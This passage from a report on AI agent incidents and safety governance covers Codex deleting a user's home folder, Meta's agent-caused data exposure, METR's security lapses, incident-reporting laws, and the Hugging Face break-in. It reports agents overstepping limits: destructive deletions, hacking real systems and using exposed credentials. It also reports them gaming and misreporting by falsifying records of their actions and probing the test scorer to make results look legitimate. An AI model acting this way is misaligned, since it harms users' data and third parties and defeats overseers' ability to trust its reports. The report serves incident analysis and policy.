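In response, OpenAI told Codex not to reuse variables such as `$HOME`, strengthened the automatic checks on high-risk deletion commands, and added safety training to discourage destructive behaviour. The instruction is the weakest of the three changes because it works only if the model follows it. A check that runs before the command can stop the deletion even if the model repeats the mistake. Training could help with a wider range of destructive actions, but nobody can be sure how the model will behave in situations the training didn't cover.

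Renascence mentions that OpenAI also closed off a way of triggering full access unintentionally. If some users had entered full access by accident, they had not knowingly accepted the risk, and the fault lay partly in the design of the settings. Shumer acknowledged using full access, so he may not have been one of them.

A useful post-mortem would also state how many people lost files and when OpenAI received the first report, and explain why neither its tests nor its staff's daily use exposed the error. The summaries of Sottiaux's follow-up give the cause and the repairs but none of this. Other companies can copy the repairs, but they would learn more from knowing why OpenAI missed the fault, because their own tests may have the same gap.

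Evidence about whether the repairs worked is indirect. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra, a later model, significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions in realistic tests. That is encouraging, but a comparison of two models doesn't show whether the new check on deletion commands helped. The complaint by lasertiger about a wrecked server involved GPT-6 Sol, a different model, and one complaint doesn't show whether such accidents have become more or less common.

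OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident includes a section on centralising and strengthening incident response, which suggests the company concluded that its handling of incidents needed work.

### Severity ratings at Meta and an outside review at Google

Meta handled its forum accident differently because it already had a system for grading incidents. Companies with such systems usually use the severity level to decide how urgently staff must respond, which managers to tell and whether to require a written review. The Decoder reports that Meta rated the accident Sev 1, but not what that rating required.

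Public evidence shows that Meta noticed, recorded and rated the exposure. Meta also looked into the causes, since the internal report mentioned other contributing issues. It is unclear from the public evidence what Meta changed afterwards. Staff may have restored the correct permissions within two hours and left the agent able to post in the same way the next day, or they may have redesigned the tool.

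A severity rating is also of limited use for learning about agents, because it measures how bad an event was or could have been, not what kind of event it was. If Meta files the forum accident with other serious data exposures and doesn't label it as involving an AI agent, someone looking for a pattern will have trouble finding it. Agents' harmless errors may receive low ratings or none, even when they have the same cause as a serious one. Anthropic's log avoids this problem because it specifically covers misbehaviour by agents.

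METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used those models. METR studied the models' capabilities and alignment and how well the companies monitored them. Such a review can find weaknesses before an accident, but Google's participation doesn't show what Google DeepMind does when an agent deletes an employee's work, or whether other teams learn about it.

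### METR's account of its own lapses

METR, a much smaller organisation, published an unusually frank account of two security incidents in August 2026. Both involved attackers, so neither is a mishap in the sense used here. But the first began with a researcher's own agent project, and the account covers nearly all eight steps.

In March, the researcher was running agents on a personal server rented from Amazon. The server held a key that let software use publicly available AI models through METR's account. The researcher had put the agents' control page online behind a Google login, but a fault in the AI-written application silently turned the login off. According to METR (2026), the page stayed open to anyone for several days.

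An attacker found it and asked an agent for the key. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 in credits, which the model's developer had given METR for free.

The most useful part of METR's account is its explanation of why it took so long to notice the problem. Its evaluations normally use enormous amounts of computing, so heavy use didn't look suspicious. Staff were also used to strange error messages, many of them spurious. The internal dashboard didn't show everyone the requests that had hit usage limits, and because the credits were free, there was no bill to alarm anyone. This resembles the normalisation of deviance in one respect, because staff had learned to treat a possible warning sign as routine, but they had good reason to, since most of the errors were harmless.

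Once METR understood that the extra use wasn't part of an evaluation, it traced the use to the server, cut off the researcher's access, replaced the exposed keys and told the developer. The security company Calif checked METR's findings. METR then tightened its rules on using company keys on personal machines, introduced a security review for applications researchers put online, and added spending alerts where it could. It also worked to reduce false alarms, which were one reason it had missed the theft.

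The account doesn't name the researcher or treat the episode as one person's failure. Cutting off the researcher's access was a sensible way to contain the damage, and the lasting changes were mostly to rules and systems. This approach is close to what advocates of a just culture recommend.

The second incident shows why a fix needs testing. In May, while METR was facing a campaign of attacks, a bug in its public viewer for agent transcripts made unpublished data accessible. The database also contained some sensitive material that METR had put there by accident. METR switched off the vulnerable part while responding to the attacks, but turned it back on a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher eventually found it and told METR, which paid a reward. METR believes the attackers never discovered the bug or reached any private data.

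METR called both events near misses and increased its spending on security. It published the account at the end of August, five months after the theft. Before publication, some of the AI companies it works with read a draft, and METR then made minor changes to the wording. Those companies trust METR with confidential information, so it risked losing business by publishing the account. The disclosure is therefore better evidence of a reporting culture than an account of something harmless would be, though METR had first concluded that no sensitive data had leaked.

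### Shumer's files, step by step

Shumer's loss is the best example for tracing all eight steps, because Shumer, the company and outside observers have each described part of it.

| Step | What is public | Where the public record stops |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Notice | Shumer saw the deletion and stopped it part-way | Whether OpenAI's systems detected anything before he complained |
| Report | He posted on X, and Ticong reports that Brockman contacted him | Whether OpenAI received the full session log |
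| Record | The AI Incident Database lists the case with four reports | Whether OpenAI has an internal entry for it |
| Classify | Sottiaux called the error an honest mistake by the model | How severe OpenAI considered it |
| Find the cause | The model redirected `$HOME`, then deleted the real home folder | The full sequence of commands, and why testing missed the fault |
| Fix | OpenAI changed Codex's instructions, deletion checks, training and route into full access | When each change reached users |
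| Test the fix | A later model did better in tests of destructive behaviour | Whether the deletion check works, and how often it fails |
| Tell others | OpenAI issued a statement in July, and Sottiaux followed up in August | How many users lost files, and whether the full post-mortem appeared |

OpenAI could fill the gap in testing quite cheaply by giving the old and new versions of Codex the same cleanup tasks on disposable machines, with full access on and a temporary folder standing in for `$HOME`. If the new version completed 100 runs without deleting the real home folder, OpenAI could be 95% confident that the failure rate on those tasks was below about 3%. It would need far more runs to rule out a rare fault. It would also need to vary the tasks, for example by including two details from earlier accidents, a stray `~/` at the end of a command and a request to tidy one folder on a Windows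 drive.

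## What must be reported outside the laboratory, and who investigates

No AI law seems to have required OpenAI to tell anyone about Shumer's files. California, New York and the European Union all have laws that make AI developers report some incidents to a public authority, but lawmakers wrote them mainly with disasters in mind.

### Three reporting laws

California's law matters most in practice, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. They must report any "critical safety incident", of which there are four kinds:

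- Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without authorisation, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

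A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's or user's control.

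New York's RAISE Act defines catastrophic risk the same way as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Wikipedia's entry on the *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists the same four kinds of incident. The main difference is the reporting deadline, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). New York's financial regulator will enforce the Act and has broad power to write rules under it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026), so the details may still change.

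The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold. A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

EU law requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents involving those models. The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, sets reporting deadlines for each kind of harm and for serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused.

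| | California | New York | European Union |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours on the same condition | "Without undue delay" in the Act, and 2 to 15 days in the code |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police for 24-hour reports | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
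| Publication | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 | Annual reports from 2028 | No duty to publish incident reports |

California's law clearly extends to models that only a developer's own staff use. The state's report form includes a question about whether the incident involved internal use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. New York requires the same safety frameworks as California, and those must cover internal use. The EU's position is less clear because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, while under the code companies are expected to manage risks throughout a model's life.

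The public will see very little of what companies report, because California exempts the reports from public records requests. According to CalMatters (2025), the reports may go to legislators and the governor, possibly without details that companies call trade secrets. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first annual summary as due on 1 January 2027.

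SB 53 also protects employees who speak up, but only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not silence or punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must provide them with an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates. A product engineer who reports that an agent destroyed a colleague's work is not covered, although California's general whistleblower law may help if the company broke a law.

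The RAISE Act has no equivalent, so employees in New York depend on the state's general labour law. In August 2026, the EU extended its whistleblower directive to breaches of the AI Act. It protects workers in any role, but only when they report a breach of the law, and most mishaps don't involve one.

### The four cases against the thresholds

Suppose all these rules had been in force at the time of each case and had applied to the company that made the model.

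| Case | Harm | California and New York | European Union |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Shlegeris, 2024 | One desktop that wouldn't start | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| Yue, 2026 | Personal emails moved to the trash | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| Meta forum, 2026 | Company and user data open to unauthorised staff for about two hours | Not reportable | Arguable, if the exposure broke European data protection rules |
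| Shumer, 2026 | Most of the files on one Mac | Not reportable | Probably not, unless the loss counts as serious harm to property |

Meta might have had to report the exposure anyway. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives companies 72 hours to tell a regulator about unauthorised access to personal data, unless the access is unlikely to put anyone at risk. But the report would be about the data, so the regulator might not learn that an agent's advice had led to the exposure.

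The American laws set the financial threshold so high that even a widespread fault might not reach it. The wrecked server that lasertiger described cost more than $10,000, and it would take about 100,000 such losses to reach $1 billion. If a faulty update did that much damage to each of 100,000 customers, the developer could still argue that these were separate incidents. It could also argue that an accidental deletion isn't a crime, a cyberattack or an escape from anyone's control.

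The consequences are more serious for near misses, because three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, which a near miss avoids or mostly avoids. Only the deception clause can apply when nobody has been hurt. If an agent tried to wipe a hospital's patient records and an engineer stopped it, the developer would have to report the incident only if the agent had been deceptive and the deception showed a greater catastrophic risk. It wouldn't have to report an agent that had simply mistaken the records for test data. All four documented cases look more like error or overeagerness than deception.

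High reporting thresholds are reasonable for an emergency agency. If it received a report for every deleted folder, it would need a large staff to read them and might miss the important ones. Legislators worried about mass casualties may also prefer a narrow law that companies will obey, because companies would fight a broader one. These are good reasons to collect reports of near misses elsewhere, but no public body is currently responsible for doing so.

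SB 53 could still cover near misses indirectly. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company that promised in its framework to log and review near misses would have to do so. But the risk of a penalty also gives companies a reason not to make that promise.

### How OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face break-in

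The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was much more serious than any of the four mishaps, but it apparently fell outside California's law too. It happened during cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, so it isn't a mishap in the sense used here. It is useful because OpenAI and others have documented in unusual detail who noticed what, and when.

Staff saw the first signs about six weeks before the attack. OpenAI wrote in August that an internal team had seen an agent using an unauthorised message board in late May, as well as agents on the internet when they shouldn't have been. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to agents using a message board, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. The on-call staff decided that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI opened a security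 incident, repaired the affected system and resumed testing. The leaders handling that incident didn't know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered.

This is closer than any of the four cases to Diane Vaughan's evidence about NASA, because it shows a laboratory repeatedly continuing after a warning. But it doesn't clearly show the normalisation of deviance, because one group saw the behaviour and another later made a decision without knowing about it. That looks more like what Vaughan called structural secrecy. Knowing how the on-call staff reasoned in June would help to distinguish the two, but OpenAI has published little about it.

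The attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and KQED quotes the company saying it matched the "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had predicted. Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI yet knew whose agents were responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. An internal alert on 19 July started the investigation that connected OpenAI's agents to the breach the next day. OpenAI told Hugging Face and disclosed its role publicly on 21 July.

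OpenAI therefore took more than a week to discover its role, then disclosed it about a day later. A reporting deadline that runs from discovery, as California's does, can't correct a delay in discovery, and it gives a company with poor monitoring more time after an incident than one that notices immediately.

OpenAI may deserve credit for reporting the incident, or it may have confessed because law enforcement was already investigating, according to *The Hugging Face Incident*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI linked the incident to its own tests. If OpenAI confessed because it feared exposure, other incidents may remain undisclosed because no victim has noticed them. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during tests. OpenAI's openness may have encouraged them, but their disclosures also show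 that such incidents had happened without the public knowing.

The first announcement was also incomplete. A week later, OpenAI (2026) added that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more in other evaluations. The technical report in August described how far the agents had reached into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. Early reports of a complicated incident are bound to be wrong or incomplete, so SB 53 allows companies to amend theirs, but it doesn't require them to.

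### Whether the law required a report

The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, thinks it "far from clear" whether the breach triggered California's reporting law or the similar laws passed in New York and Illinois. Politico reported that the breach fell outside California's rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

Nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, so whether OpenAI had to report the incident depends on the deception clause. Outside researchers found that some agents tried to falsify records of their own actions, mainly to fool the test's automated scorer. The state could argue that the scorer was part of OpenAI's monitoring, and that OpenAI had designed the test to provoke hacking, not deception. OpenAI could reply that cheating on a test isn't subverting safety controls, and that the incident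 didn't show a materially greater risk of 50 deaths. Both readings are plausible, which is a problem because the law gives a company 15 days to decide.

The EU's code fits better, because it gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. But a model that OpenAI never meant to release was mainly responsible for the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale during most of it, played a smaller part.

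Before SB 53, California's governor vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. OpenAI opposed that bill and now wants California to strengthen SB 53.

### Three researchers and six days

OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help check what had happened in the affected networks. It also invited METR and Redwood Research, the organisation that Shlegeris runs, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in detail.

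Two METR staff members and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. The agreement originally allowed two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August after they raised questions about the data and its gaps. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

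The researchers had agreed to answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did, why they did it, whether they concealed it, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. The agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and repairs were adequate. The researchers couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI had also made inaccessible to its own staff.

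OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from removals noted in the report. It also admitted that it depends on good relations with AI companies and had worried about discouraging them from inviting investigators in future. This worry had affected some of its judgements during drafting and editing, though it stood by its conclusions.

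Some critics found these terms unacceptable. In the comments on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* posted on the forum LessWrong, one reader called the team far too small and the scope far too narrow. Another said that nobody should call a report independent when the company under investigation can edit it and decide whether to invite the investigators back. That reader praised the researchers and blamed OpenAI for the terms.

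Critics also objected that METR had relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. METR reported a case in which an analysing agent failed to make clear that another agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive, but found no specific evidence that this failure was intentional. Three people could not have read all the transcripts in six days, since many ran to millions of tokens (short pieces of text). More time or a larger team would have helped, as would a second set of analysing agents running on another company's model.

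The inquiry still corrected the public account of why the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had originally said that they did it to get the test's solutions. METR, an outside group with access to the evidence, found that they already had a way to produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could make their results look legitimate. The correction matters to anyone trying to prevent a similar break-in.

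However, METR didn't examine the part of the incident most revealing about safety culture. The terms of its review excluded OpenAI's investigation, and nearly all its data came from 7 July or later. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of what happened after staff noticed the message board in May, and why they let the test continue in June. The LessWrong commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticized the company's report for including almost none of its employees' reasoning.

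OpenAI has since said it is writing clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern, who must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Reason's idea of a flexible culture includes this kind of authority. Outsiders would need records of alerts to know whether staff use that authority.

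Public officials have also started questioning OpenAI. Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena, and other states asked it to preserve documents. Senator Josh Hawley planned a subcommittee investigation and sent 16 questions to answer by 1 October, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. These officials can demand documents that OpenAI would rather keep private, but they don't have specialists in AI agents always available.

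### Proposals for independent investigation

Shortly before it went to OpenAI, METR published its view of how incidents should be investigated. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or reviewing it closely.

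The first group of questions concerns the misbehaviour itself. Investigators would establish which models were involved, what safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether they deceived people or worked together. They would also test whether the agents would have done something worse in different circumstances.

The other questions are about causes. METR wants to know whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with its origins. To answer them, investigators would need to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they could also retrain a model without part of the data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, with a narrower one first to establish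 the basic facts.

Its work at OpenAI covered much of the first group and very little of the second. But even the complete list is mainly about why a model misbehaved, so it would explain little about the Meta forum accident, where it matters more whether somebody allowed the agent to post without approval. Investigators who wanted to learn about safety culture would also have to ask who saw the warning signs, whom they told, and what pressure there was to keep going.

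Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want a government body to investigate instead. According to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, they would model it on the National Transportation Safety Board, which can compel testimony, require airlines to preserve wreckage and hire outside experts. They object mainly that everyone known to have examined the Hugging Face incident did so with OpenAI's consent. To protect developers, they would open investigations only in response to clear triggers, limit them to the incident, keep some information confidential and have one agency lead.

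Such a body could have questioned OpenAI's staff about the June decision even if the company objected. But it would probably never investigate an accident involving an inbox or a home folder, and it shouldn't, because a full investigation is too expensive when the cause is simple.

### A shared scheme for near misses

Everyday mishaps and near misses need a simpler process. Laboratories could send confidential accounts to a neutral body that would remove names, look for patterns and warn other laboratories, much as NASA does for aviation. A useful account could briefly describe the model, the software around it, the permission mode, the request, the action and what stopped it. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that Wiener and two other state lawmakers called for an industry-wide safety pact in September. Such a pact could include a reporting scheme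 like this.

Pooling reports helps most with rare faults. Suppose, for illustration, that four laboratories each run 25,000 sessions a week, and a fault common to all their agents occurs once in 100,000 sessions. Each laboratory has about a 3% chance of seeing the fault at least twice in a week, which might be enough to suggest a pattern. If they pool their reports, the chance rises to about 26%. Pooling doesn't have this benefit if the fault is limited to one company's software.

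Making an accident public isn't always enough to prevent another, though. Claude Code's deletion of a home folder was public seven months before Shumer's loss, but nobody had the job of sending the case to every company with a coding agent and asking whether they had tested for that failure.

Companies would worry about legal liability, because a near-miss report is written proof that a company knew about a danger, and anyone harmed later could use it in court. Alabama's subpoena shows the worry is realistic, and a promise of confidentiality between companies wouldn't block a court order. American hospitals faced the same problem until Congress passed a law in 2005 that keeps most reports to patient safety organisations out of lawsuits. The law doesn't protect the original medical records. A similar law for AI could protect the report and its analysis but leave the session logs open to investigators,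 so a company couldn't hide evidence by reporting it.

Competition creates another difficulty, because a report may reveal an unreleased model or how a company trains it. OpenAI limited METR to 30 verbatim extracts of its agents' reasoning for this reason. But a report on a deleted home folder needs no details about training. Removing names would help less than in aviation, because there are so few leading laboratories that a competitor could often guess which one had filed a report. If banks and software companies that use agents joined too, the source of an ordinary report would be harder to guess. Regulators may also be suspicious of rivals exchanging information, but a US law of 2015 set a precedent by exempting companies from antitrust rules when they share information about cyber threats.

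The security objection is harder to answer, because a collection of ways agents have defeated safeguards would help attackers, and METR's faulty transcript viewer shows that even an organisation trusted with secrets can expose them. The scheme could accept only mishaps and send anything resembling an escape to a small, restricted group. It could also delay alerts until a fix was available and destroy the original reports, as NASA does, but then nobody could go back to them if a later case made them look important.

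The incentive to report may be the hardest part of aviation's system to copy. The FAA can waive a penalty for a pilot who files a report, but an AI scheme would have no penalty to waive, because no regulator punishes engineers for approving a bad command. An engineer is more likely to fear a manager or the ridicule of colleagues. Only the laboratory can promise that an honest report won't count against the engineer, and it could put that promise in writing without a new law.
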